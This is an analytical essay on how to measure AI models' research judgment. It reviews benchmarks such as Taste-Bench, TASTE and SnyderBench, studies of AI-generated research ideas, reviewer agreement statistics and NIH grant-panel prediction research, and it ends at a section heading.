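A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed 4,657 decision points, then applied a set of rules to reject all but 1,809. Four other models tried to answer each question from the wording of its two options alone. If all four got a question right, Pan and colleagues discarded it as trivial, which left 729. The four models then read the full record, including the results, and Pan and colleagues kept a question only if all four agreed with its label. This left 502 questions, or 10.8% of the original decision points. Of these, 330 are detours and only 112 concern research.

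Models must pick the right option whichever order the two are shown in, so random guessing scores 25%. The best of the 14 models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 59.7% across the engineering and research questions. Without the both-orders rule, it averaged 65.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving models more time to reason made almost no difference.

Pan and colleagues used another model to estimate how far ahead someone would need to see to justify the right choice. Scores were lower when the deciding evidence came later.

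| When the evidence is available | Questions | Average score of the 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact is already visible | 158 | 62.3% |
| Earlier hints are enough | 219 | 42.9% |
| The next observation settles it | 56 | 31.5% |
| It takes further work | 69 | 21.0% |

Three-quarters of the questions are in the top two rows, where careful reading could be enough to answer them. The bottom row comes closest to testing research judgment, since a researcher rarely has decisive evidence before choosing. The results in that row could be read as showing that models have almost no such judgment.

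The score in the bottom row is too low for that explanation, though. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer in both orders on 89% of all the questions. If it was about as consistent on the hardest ones, where it scored 21.7%, it picked the wrong direction both times on about two-thirds of them. Flipping a coin for each question and keeping the same answer in both orders would be wrong on only about half.

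The selection of questions probably explains much of this. In every detour question, an agent had already chosen the wrong direction, just as the researchers had in Anthropic's 129 moments. Other models may be prone to the same mistake. The filter for trivial questions adds to the effect. On the parallel engineering questions, the four filtering models picked the right option from its wording alone 76% to 86% of the time before the filter, and 35% to 64% afterwards. The filter was meant to remove questions whose wording gave away the answer, but it also removes decisions where the more sensible-sounding option really was better. Taste-Bench is therefore weak evidence of how often models choose well in ordinary work.

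Pan and colleagues also can't show whether models choose better than experts, because they don't report expert scores. Two people reviewed 100 questions and chose a direction for each before seeing the results, but the paper reports only the verdicts they gave after seeing the results.

Those verdicts agreed with the label in 170 of 172 cases, or 98.8%. This is weak support for the labels, because the reviewers had just read how each direction turned out. The four filtering models had also seen the results. The 98.8% figure also leaves out 28 verdicts of no clear preference, an option meant for cases where neither direction was meaningfully better or the choice didn't explain the difference in results.

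**Each label rests on one run of each direction.** If the choice of direction made no difference and every attempt had a 50% chance of passing, half of all pairs would still contain one pass and one failure, and a model looking for the decision that caused the difference could often find a plausible one. Pan and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to reject cases where the difference was due to luck, but it had to judge this from the same two runs.

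Detour labels also don't establish whether the successful direction would have worked at the original decision point. The agent took it only after the abandoned direction had failed, and may have learned something from that failure that made the second attempt work.

The best evidence that the labels reflect more than luck comes from new runs. Pan and colleagues gave an agent written advice to take the labeled direction at each decision point on 41 software tasks. Its success rate rose from 14.6% to 39.0%. The advice also described the situation at each decision point, which may explain some of the gain, but labels based mostly on luck are unlikely to have helped this much. When the advice came from a small model trained on questions from other tasks, the success rate was 33.7%.

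A better check would be to have an agent start from each of 100 decision points and pursue both directions ten times each. This would take 2,000 runs, fewer than the 2,677 engineering attempts that Pan and colleagues began with. The repeated runs would give a success rate for each direction instead of a single result. They would also provide an estimate of the noise ceiling, which Taste-Bench lacks.

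### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Opinions of a proposal are much easier to get than results, but they can be a poor substitute. Two linked studies compared ideas from AI and human experts before and after anyone had tried them.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers in natural language processing each wrote an idea for a new way of prompting language models, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style. In a small check, experts guessing whether an idea came from the AI or a human were right only half the time. Then 79 experts rated the ideas from 1 to 10. The AI's ideas scored 5.64 for novelty and the humans' scored 4.84. The overall scores were close, at 4.85 for the AI's ideas and 4.68 for the humans'.

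The comparison somewhat favored the AI. The researchers had ten days, and most came up with their idea on the spot. On average, they ranked it in the top 43% of their own past ideas, so it was generally not their best. The agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and entered the ones it ranked highest.

For the 2025 study, 43 researchers each carried out one of these ideas within three months. They chose their topics, but Si and colleagues assigned each a random idea so that nobody could pick the most promising ones. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the method itself. 58 experts reviewed the finished papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

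| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas went from leading to trailing on every measure. Their scores fell significantly further than those of the human ideas, but the human ideas' final lead could be due to chance. That lead is statistically significant on most measures if each review counts as independent evidence, but on none if each project counts once. Counting projects is more appropriate because the four or five reviews of a project all assess the same idea and the same person's work.

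Some of the fall may be regression to the mean. The AI ideas in the 2025 study averaged 5.38 overall before researchers carried them out, while the agent's own top picks in 2024 averaged 4.83. If the higher average came from lucky first reviews, luck could explain up to about half of the difference in how far the overall scores fell. Luck would explain less if the sample included AI ideas that a human had selected, which averaged 5.32 in 2024.

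The projects were also not perfectly matched. Researchers spent about 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human idea, although reviewers rated the code quality equally. The AI often proposed experiments that were too expensive. In six projects, for example, researchers replaced its planned human evaluations with automatic ones. When Si and colleagues left these six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores.

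A more important reason for the fall is that reviewers of an untested proposal often assume it will work. One wrote that an AI idea would be a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. Once reviewers had results, they almost always considered them, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that few had mentioned before.

Unlike project logs, this study includes results for ideas that the researchers might never have chosen themselves, because it assigned ideas at random. But each idea got only one attempt, and its final score was still the opinion of reviewers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also far behind current models, so the study is weak evidence about whose ideas would do better today.

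The gap between ratings and results is more likely to matter for newer tests. On most measures, ideas' scores before execution correlated only weakly with their scores afterward. For the AI ideas, excitement scores before and after execution had a moderate negative correlation, so a lab that funded the ideas reviewers found most exciting would probably have ended up with less exciting projects than if it had chosen at random.

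## Using expert opinion as the ground truth: how far reviewers agree

Some research decisions, including most choices between problems, never produce a measurable result. For example, nobody can pursue two agendas for preventing deception by future AI systems and then measure which one prevented more of it. Baig and colleagues point out that much AI safety research involves forecasting risks from future systems, or working out what a model believes and intends. For decisions like these, the opinion of experienced researchers is usually the only ground truth available.

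Expert opinion is a weak ground truth if the experts disagree. In a side experiment, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare proposals generated by Claude Opus 4.6 with human-written ones, and each side won about half the time. The researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time. Judges choosing at random would have produced both results however good or bad the AI's proposals were, so the even split doesn't show that the two sets were equally good. Baig and colleagues attribute the split mostly to noise.

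Partial agreement causes a milder version of the problem, because labels from experts have a noise ceiling, as single runs of an experiment do. If each expert independently picks the better proposal 70% of the time, a model that always picked it would match a given expert on 70% of pairs, and could score 100% only by reproducing that expert's mistakes. A second expert would match the first on only 58% of pairs.

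A model can therefore beat the agreement rate among experts just by learning what most of them think. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected ratings from 6,749 scientists of hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. A small model trained on these preferences predicted them better than the reviewers agreed with each other. But the scientists favored probable, familiar hypotheses over novel ones. A model that predicts their preferences well has presumably learned to favor familiar hypotheses too, whether or not that leads to better science.

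### Three ways to measure agreement

Suppose two reviewers score the same four proposals, and the funder counts a score of at least 4 as a vote to approve. One reviewer gives scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1, and the other gives 4, 2, 3 and 3. Both approve the first proposal, they split on the second, and both reject the last two. They agree on three of the four proposals, so their raw agreement is 75%.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. One reviewer approves half of the proposals and the other approves a quarter. If their decisions were unrelated, they would both approve one-eighth of the proposals and both reject three-eighths, so they would agree on half. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of chance-corrected agreement, is the reviewers' improvement over chance divided by the improvement that perfect agreement would give. It is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as expected by chance.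 Here they agree on three-quarters of the proposals, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.5.

The intraclass correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is the share of the variation in individual scores that comes from differences between proposals. The rest comes from differences between reviewers of the same proposal. The average scores in the example are 4.5, 3, 2.5 and 2, which have a variance of 1.17. The two scores for each proposal differ by one or two points, which implies a variance between reviewers of 1.25. Averaging two scores halves that to 0.63, so differences between proposals account for about 0.54 of the 1.17. The intraclass correlation is 0.54/(0.54 + 1.25), or 0.30.

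The same eight scores can therefore appear in a paper as 75%, 0.5 or 0.30. Raw agreement is most misleading when reviewers reject nearly everything. Two committees that each reject 90% of proposals at random will agree on 82% of them. The intraclass correlation depends on how much the proposals vary, so it falls if someone has already removed the weak ones, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

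### Sending the same work to reviewers twice

In *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review*, Cole, Cole and Simon (1981) sent 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already judged to a new set of reviewers. The proposals came from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, and the foundation had funded about half of them. Funding by the new reviewers' scores would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions. Random decisions would have reversed half, so the chance-corrected agreement was about 0.5. The reversals came from disagreement among qualified reviewers, and Cole and colleagues found no sign that the foundation had picked biased ones. Whether a proposal was funded depended about as much on which reviewers happened to read it as on the proposal and its author.

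*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by Cortes and Lawrence, describes a similar experiment they ran in 2014 as program chairs of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Two committees independently reviewed the same 166 papers. Both accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43, so each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. They agreed on 74% of the papers, but committees this selective would agree on 61% by chance. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.33. Cortes and Lawrence also estimated that half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective.

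The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with about 35% expected by chance (Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). Again, roughly half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun its reviews.

Agreement was lowest in a study of medical grant applications. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the panels that the US National Institutes of Health uses to assess grants. They had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications, and the intraclass correlation was zero. The reviewers also disagreed about the applications' strengths and weaknesses, and about how much a given number of weaknesses should worsen a score.

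However, all 25 applications were good enough for the NIH to fund, 16 on the first attempt and nine after revision. The zero agreement therefore shows that reviewers can't reliably rank strong applications, but they may still be able to tell strong ones from weak ones. This is still a problem for a lab testing research judgment, because choosing between two serious directions is much more like ranking the applications in Pier and colleagues' pool than like screening unsorted submissions.

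Averaging scores from more reviewers makes the result more reliable. If single scores have an intraclass correlation of 0.30, the average of *k* reviewers has a reliability of 0.3*k*/(1 + 0.3(*k* − 1)), which is 0.56 for three reviewers and 0.81 for ten. But averaging only reduces errors that reviewers make independently, so it doesn't correct a mistaken belief that the whole field shares. Even a perfectly reliable panel may not predict which projects succeed.

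### How TASTE was built

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. For each one, Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have prompted it, such as why defenses against malicious instructions score well on benchmarks but fail in use. The team added some questions of its own, for a total of 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and a series of automated filters, with some human feedback, cut these to three. One filter selected for proposals that resembled the human-written ones, because the team had found that resemblance was a good sign of quality.

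Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then rated the 135 proposals. For each question, four of them independently read the three proposals, scored each from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher), and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. This is a good design because two people who talk to each other tend to converge whether or not they are right, but their conversation can't make them agree with a pair they never spoke to.

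| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement between researchers, which fell from 53% to 49%. The usual summary, that discussion and confidence filtering raised agreement from 53% to 68%, is accurate, but the gain was confined to preferences that researchers felt sure of. Discussing a proposal may have taught them which of their opinions deserved confidence. Chance may also have contributed, since the 68% is based on about 60 comparisons and is the highest figure among the six combinations of confidence level and stage.

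Baig and colleagues built the final test from pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about after discussion. They allowed the two proposals in a pair to come from different questions, which greatly increased the number of available pairs, and let no proposal appear more than ten times. This left 92 pairs.

They estimate human accuracy on these pairs at 77%. Often no single outside researcher had scored both proposals, so they drew one score for each proposal from researchers in the other discussion pairs and checked whether the labeled winner scored higher. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the more usual method of comparing that researcher's two scores gives 83%.

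The TASTE researchers agreed 77% of the time, the same raw rate as the NeurIPS committees in 2021. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement when researchers pick one of two options, and about 65% when committees reject most papers. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.54 for TASTE and about 0.34 for NeurIPS. The TASTE figure is higher, but its pairs were chosen because researchers were likely to agree on them.

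### How the models did

Fable 5 scored 60%, the best of 19 models. Kimi K3 scored 59%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. The average was 52%.

These scores are so close to chance that the ranking means little. A model that guessed would score within about ten points of 50% on 95% of such tests, and the best of 19 guessing models would score about 60% on average. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and extra effort brought a similar gain when it had to score proposals one at a time. No other model improved with effort in both settings.

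Small changes in the instructions moved the scores by as much as the gaps between models. The headline figures come from asking each model to predict how a particular researcher had rated the proposals. Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62% when it was asked which proposal it thought was better. Kimi K3 reached 66% when the models also saw examples of the researchers' ratings. The models often used these examples to work out which techniques a given researcher liked, so they could score well without judging the research.

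The models were clearly weakest on the 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question. When Fable 5 could see the questions, it got 69% of the different-question pairs right but only 31% of the same-question pairs. Most other models also scored below 50% on the same-question pairs. The instructions for both raters and models were to judge the research itself, not how well it answered the question, but the models often did the opposite. Hiding the question raised the average score of five leading models on these pairs by 17 points. Eighteen pairs is a tiny sample, but a score well below chance suggests that a model is responding to a real feature of the proposals and weighting it differently from the raters.

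Newer models did not do consistently better. Haiku 4.5, the oldest of the 19 models, scored 56%, and Opus 5, the newest, scored 51%. Baig and colleagues note that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are near chance on TASTE despite being among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Either judgment about safety proposals does not improve with the skills those tests measure, or TASTE measures that judgment poorly, and it's hard to tell which with only 92 pairs.

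One objection is that the researchers had only 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models judged from the proposals and the instructions. A researcher about to spend four months on a project would look up earlier work and perhaps run a small experiment. Baig and colleagues analyzed 129 recorded disagreements and found that 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal, 6% because both sides found the text confusing and 9% because someone didn't know about earlier research. More time would probably have resolved many of these.

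Baig and colleagues think limited time is part of the reason AI proposals can pass for human ones. In December 2025, they entered two AI-written proposals in the real selection round for the fellowship. One ranked 37th of 74 and the other ranked last, but no selector noticed that a model had written them.

The comparison also favors humans, because the 77% describes researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague. Before discussion, confident preferences with a two-point gap matched other researchers' scores only 59% of the time on different-question pairs. The labels were noisier at that stage, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Fable 5's 60%, but it suggests that a researcher working alone might not have beaten the best models by much, if at all. The published result supports only the claim that models match the final labels less well than researchers do after discussion.

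### What the filters kept out

Baig and colleagues filtered for pairs of proposals on which humans agree, because the right answer is unclear when they disagree. A simple calculation supports this choice. If experts make independent errors, 53% agreement means that each picks the better proposal only about 62% of the time. A model with perfect judgment would therefore have scored about 62% on the unfiltered pairs, which is hard to distinguish from a mediocre model's score. At 77% agreement, the same calculation gives a maximum score of about 87%, or higher if the confident researchers who set the labels were more accurate than the colleagues who checked them.

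They also argue that predicting expert opinion is useful in itself, because a model that did it well could stand in for a colleague's feedback. This is a fair defense of the test as a measure of usefulness, but agreeing with experts isn't the same as having good judgment.

TASTE provides little evidence about close decisions because it requires a two-point gap between the scores in each pair. Of the researchers' scores, 72% were a 2 or a 3, but a two-point gap always involves a 1, a 4 or a 5. Every pair therefore includes at least one proposal that someone thought stood out, whereas researchers in a real meeting spend most of their time on proposals that everyone would give a 3. A model could do well on TASTE by spotting the occasional bad proposal and still be useless in such a meeting.

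The proposals were also fairly conventional before any expert saw them because, as Baig and colleagues acknowledge, the filter for resemblance to human work made them less novel. The researchers who judged them, however, did not reward conventional ideas. When five leading models rated which proposal in each pair was newer, their ratings correlated with the researchers' preferences at between 0.36 and 0.51. The models' ratings of importance barely correlated with those preferences but largely determined the models' own choices. The models could apparently recognize the novelty that the researchers liked but gave it little weight.

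When expert opinion is the ground truth, a model loses a point each time it is right and the experts are wrong. If the labels are wrong on 13% of pairs, a model with perfect judgment scores 87%, while one that makes all the same mistakes as the raters scores 100%. A very high score would therefore be a reason to suspect that the model is imitating the raters.

But siding with the majority against an eccentric rater can't explain the low scores so far. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the outside researchers' scores went against the label. Fable 5 agreed with the label on nine of these, and on about 40 of the 63 pairs where most of their scores supported it. Reversing the 16 disputed labels would lower its score on these 79 pairs from 62% to 59%.

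The labels also fall short of a broad expert consensus, since two researchers supplied 65 of the 92, and one of those two supplied 38. Four proposals each appear in ten pairs, so a model that misjudges one of them can lose up to 11 percentage points. Removing the pairs that contain those four leaves 52, on which Fable 5 scored 62% and the estimate for humans drops to 70%. An eight-point gap on 52 pairs could easily be due to chance.

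The 77% figure may also be somewhat too high. Baig and colleagues used the same ratings to show that their filters raised agreement and to estimate agreement on the pairs that remained, so a lucky sample would have inflated both results. Applying the same filters to a new set of proposals would settle this.

A lab building its own version could keep the disputed pairs and change the scoring. If seven out of ten researchers prefer one proposal, the right forecast is 70%, and the lab can score each model by the squared difference between its forecast and the actual split. The disputed pairs would then test whether a model can predict that researchers will be closely divided.

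Baig and colleagues traced 23% of disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Experiments could settle many of these without expert opinion. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. No experiment can settle those, so the most testers can do is state whose priorities they used.

### Comparing models with one leading scholar

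Political scientists Hall and Myers created SnyderBench, which uses expert opinion to compare models with Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics who was Hall's advisor. They gave 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. Each model then wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics, and more than 260 of the proposals were usable.

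Graders compared these with proposals condensed from Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Some graders were AI models and others were PhD candidates in American politics, whom Hall and Myers chose partly because they didn't know Snyder's work well. For each pair, the graders judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach more about something important if nobody knew the answer yet.

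On design, GPT-4 beat Snyder only 9% of the time, but nearly all frontier models released since January 2026 have won more than half of their comparisons, according to both the human and the AI graders. Older models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which confuses the effect of the policy with whatever led those states to adopt it. Newer models look for natural experiments, in which something close to chance decides who is affected.

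The agreement between the two kinds of grader matters because AI judges may be biased, and a preference for the models' designs among the AI graders alone would be easy to dismiss. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 newer models. Most had faded, but the tendency of AI judges to prefer their own output had grown stronger. Bao and colleagues also found that AI judges strongly favored AI-written hypotheses when rating novelty.

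Even so, the comparison somewhat favors the models. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and the graders presumably judged them by today's standards of design. Snyder's designs also had to work with existing data, whereas a proposal can assume that the records are available and the natural experiment is clean. In Si and colleagues' study, problems of that kind came to light only after researchers began carrying out the AI-written ideas.

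Graders found most of the models' proposed questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's. Yet Hall and Myers also report that the human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better. These findings can both be true. Suppose each grader prefers Snyder's question in 70% of pairs, but the pairs in which one grader prefers the model's question are unrelated to those in which another does. Two graders would then agree on 58% of pairs, which is the rate expected by chance given their 70% preferences, so their chance-corrected agreement would be zero. They would share a general preference for Snyder's questions but wouldn't agree on which of the models' questions were good.

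Shared standards probably explain much of the difference between the two results. Political scientists learn the same rules for separating cause from coincidence, and a grader can point to the flaw in a bad design, but no such rules exist for judging importance. Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a question may not be a meaningful concept in a field like theirs, or that people may value a question partly because a human asked it. The second explanation can't easily account for grades given blind, unless the graders could tell the human proposals from the AI ones.

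Reviewers could also disagree because question quality is real but hard to see. PhD candidates who are new to a body of work may disagree where senior scholars would not. In the management study by Gong and colleagues, journal editors and board members voting together matched pitches to journal tiers well above chance, so experienced judges in a neighboring field seem to share some standard. Hall and Myers could test this by having twenty scholars rate the same questions, splitting them at random into two groups of ten and comparing the groups' average ratings. If the averages are unrelated, there is no shared standard for the models to meet. If they match well, scholars do share a standard, the models' questions are worse by it, and single graders were too noisy to show this.

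## What studies of grant panels found about predicting success

Research funders faced this problem long before anyone compared AI models with experts. A panel that funds the highest-scoring proposals is predicting that they will achieve more than the rest, but the funder sees results almost only from the projects it funded.

The best data come from the NIH. One to three reviewers read each application and give it a first score. The panel rejects the weakest 40% to 50% without discussion, debates the rest and averages its members' final scores. The NIH converts the average to a percentile, where 0 is best, and its institutes mostly fund applications in order of percentile until the money runs out.

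### Two verdicts on the same grants

Two early studies found no sign that these scores predicted a grant's results. Berg (2013) found no correlation between percentile scores and publications in more than 400 renewed grants at one NIH institute. Danthi and colleagues (2014) found no correlation between percentile scores and publications or citations in 1,492 grants from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

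Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) then studied a far larger sample of 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and the patents that built on them. A panel score one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents, and 22% fewer papers among the 0.1% most cited of their year.

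These figures compare grants that the same panel scored in the same year, for applicants with similar careers and publication records. If the applicants' backgrounds differed, a panel could seem good at judging proposals just by favoring famous applicants, whose papers tend to attract citations whatever they propose. The gap in citations was 20% before Li and Agha controlled for applicants' backgrounds, and most of it remained afterward. A test of an AI model needs the same control if the proposals reveal who wrote them.

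A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalyzed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They dropped the quarter of grants with percentile scores worse than 20, because the NIH by then seldom funded such applications. Among the remaining 102,740, scores accounted for less than 1% of the variation in citations (r² = 0.0078). In random pairs of one grant with above-median citations and one below the median, the more-cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile score of 0, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

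Press coverage split the same way. Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* quoted the economist Lars Lefgren, who took Li and Agha's results to mean that reviewers "do on average have a clue". Lab Manager called the NIH's system flawed in its headline about the reanalysis.

### How both headlines could be true

Fang and colleagues found that each percentile point of improvement in a grant's score went with 9.6 more citations on average. A ten-point improvement would then correspond to 96 citations, about a third of the 291 that the average grant received in Li and Agha's data. But citation counts for grants with the same score differed by much more than that.

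In the restricted sample, percentile scores had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, and a score one standard deviation better was associated with about 54 more citations. Fang and colleagues reported a squared correlation of 0.0078, or a correlation of about 0.09, which implies that citation counts had a standard deviation of about 610. A score is therefore nearly useless for predicting how one grant will turn out, but a funder that awards thousands of grants still gains from following the scores.

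Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications and let chance or the funder's priorities decide among them. *Research Funding*, a 2016 article by the same team, uses the reanalysis to argue for a modified lottery. If the NIH could fund only half of that top 20%, choosing the better-scored half would improve the average percentile by about five points compared with choosing at random. At 9.6 citations per point, the lottery would give up 48 citations per grant, or roughly a sixth of the average. The time saved on reviewing might justify this loss, but it isn't negligible.

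The reanalysis also found that grants scoring 2 or better attracted significantly more citations than those with worse scores, but from 3 onward, grants at no score attracted significantly more than those at all the worse scores. This is weak evidence that scores stop predicting citations at 3. With only about 4,900 grants at each percentile, the difference between two neighboring averages has a standard error of about 12 citations, larger than the 9.6-citation difference the test would need to detect. Li and Agha, who fitted a smooth curve, found that scores predicted citations especially well among the best-reviewed grants.

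Fang and colleagues raise a better objection to the correlation. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while the NIH became more selective, so later grants would have both better scores and more citations even if panels had no skill. But Li and Agha remove this trend by comparing grants within the same panel and year. The gap in citations was about the same with these comparisons (20%) as without them (19%), though the gap in publications shrank from 15% to 9%.

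Small samples explain only some of the earlier null results. If the true correlation is 0.09, a study of 400 grants would detect it about 42% of the time, so Berg's null result is unsurprising. Danthi and colleagues studied 1,492 grants, which would be enough to detect it about 90% of the time. But they adjusted for many other variables, which may have removed part of the correlation.

### Correcting for the applications nobody funded

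All these studies measured the panels' skill only on applications that the panels had already selected. This is called range restriction, and it makes a good panel look worse than it is because the studies don't measure the easiest part of its job, separating strong applications from weak ones.

The size of the effect follows from a simple model. Let *X* be the panel's score and *Y* the outcome each project would have if funded, both scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over all applications. If their correlation is *r*, then *Y* = *rX* + *e*, where *e* is everything the panel failed to foresee and has variance 1 − *r*². Funding only the highest scores shrinks the standard deviation of *X* to some smaller value *u* but leaves *e* unchanged. Among funded projects, the covariance of *X* and *Y* is therefore *ru*², and the standard deviation of *Y* is √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²). Dividing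 the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation that a study of funded projects would find:

*r*′ = *ru*/√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

If scores follow a normal distribution and the funder takes the top 20%, the standard deviation of scores among funded projects is about 0.47 times that among all applications (*u* ≈ 0.47). If the panel's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with outcomes across all applications, the correlation among funded projects is only 0.26. The scores then account for 25% of the variation in outcomes across all applications but 7% among funded projects.

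The result of applying the formula in reverse to Fang and colleagues' 0.09 depends heavily on the assumptions. With *u* = 0.47, the correlation over all applications is 0.19. But percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so if citations fell in a straight line with percentile, *u* would be about 0.19 and the corrected correlation 0.42. Both estimates use the same grants but extend the trend differently to the 80% of applications outside the sample. The straight line can't be right, because it would give negative citations to applications beyond roughly the 40th percentile. That makes 0.42 too high, but data on the funded grants aren't enough to determine the right figure.

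The correction also assumes that outcomes are equally unpredictable at every score and that the funder selected on the score alone. The second assumption fails at the NIH often enough to matter. Fang and colleagues cite a government report that 13% of these grants in fiscal years 2003 to 2007 went to applications with scores worse than the cutoff. Li and Agha found that among the 1% of grants with percentiles worse than 50, the worse-scored ones had more citations. NIH staff presumably made these exceptions because they saw something in the applications that the panel had missed or undervalued. Treating them as typical low-scoring applications would make the panel look worse than it was.

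### Following the papers that journals rejected

Studies of journal submissions can get around the missing outcomes, because authors usually submit rejected manuscripts elsewhere. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, of which 757 later appeared in other journals (Physics Today, *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, 2014). Manuscripts that reviewers rated more highly generally received more citations, but the journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers.

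Missing all of the top 14 papers doesn't show that the three journals were worse than chance at spotting exceptional papers, though people often cite it as a spectacular failure. The journals accepted only 62 of the 819 manuscripts that were eventually published, or 7.6%, and a random choice of 62 would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. The result is evidence against the journals being very good at spotting such papers. If a top paper had been three times as likely as average to be accepted, they would have missed all 14 only about 3% of the time.

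The journals may not have been trying to pick the most-cited papers, either. Fiona Godlee, then editor of the *British Medical Journal*, pointed out that a journal may turn down an excellent biotechnology study because it is outside the journal's clinical focus. Scoring experts' choices by citations assumes that the experts were trying to pick work that would be highly cited.

Publication in a famous journal also brings readers, so accepted papers may gather more citations for that reason alone. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* therefore compares each rejected manuscript with other papers in the journal that eventually published it. Rejected manuscripts gained 40% as many citations as the median paper there. Prestige can't easily explain the gap, since both appeared in the same journal. Reviewers at the journals that rejected them seem to have noticed real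 weaknesses, or at least features that later readers also disliked.

*Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts*, a smaller study, supports the same conclusion. Papers that a journal on social simulation had rejected averaged 13.7 citations after appearing in other journals, compared with 34.4 for the journal's own articles. More than half of these papers appeared in journals with a higher impact factor, but only 38% of that group were cited more than the first journal's articles from the same year.

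This method works less well for grants because a project without funding may shrink, change direction or never start, while a finished manuscript stays much the same wherever it is published.

### What the money itself does

Funding pays for staff, equipment and time, so funded researchers might publish more than rejected ones even if the panel had chosen at random. The difference in publications between the two groups combines the panel's skill with the effect of the money.

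Regression discontinuity separates the effect of a grant from the panel's skill at choosing applicants by comparing applications just above and just below the funding line. Any jump in later output at that line should come from the money. Jacob and Lefgren (2011) used this method on NIH grants and found that winning one led to only about one additional publication over the next five years. They warned that this may understate the effect, because some rejected applicants found money elsewhere.

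If funded applicants went on to publish nine papers each and rejected ones six, and the jump at the funding line was one paper, then the grant would explain one paper of the three-paper gap and differences between the applicants would explain the other two. The panel would deserve credit only for the part of those two papers that nobody could have predicted from the applicants' records. This calculation assumes that the money helps every applicant as much as it helps those near the line, but a strong laboratory with other grants may gain little from one more, while a weak one may depend on it.

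The effect of funding also depends on which outcome a study measures. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* finds that NIH funding increases how many papers a laboratory publishes but hardly changes the average paper's citation rate. Benavente and colleagues (2012) likewise found that grants from Chile's national research fund affected the quantity of publications but not their quality. Because the award itself raises the number of papers, that number is a poor measure of whether the panel chose well. For the same reason, an AI lab comparing two research directions has to give both the same computing budget.

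### Lotteries as experiments

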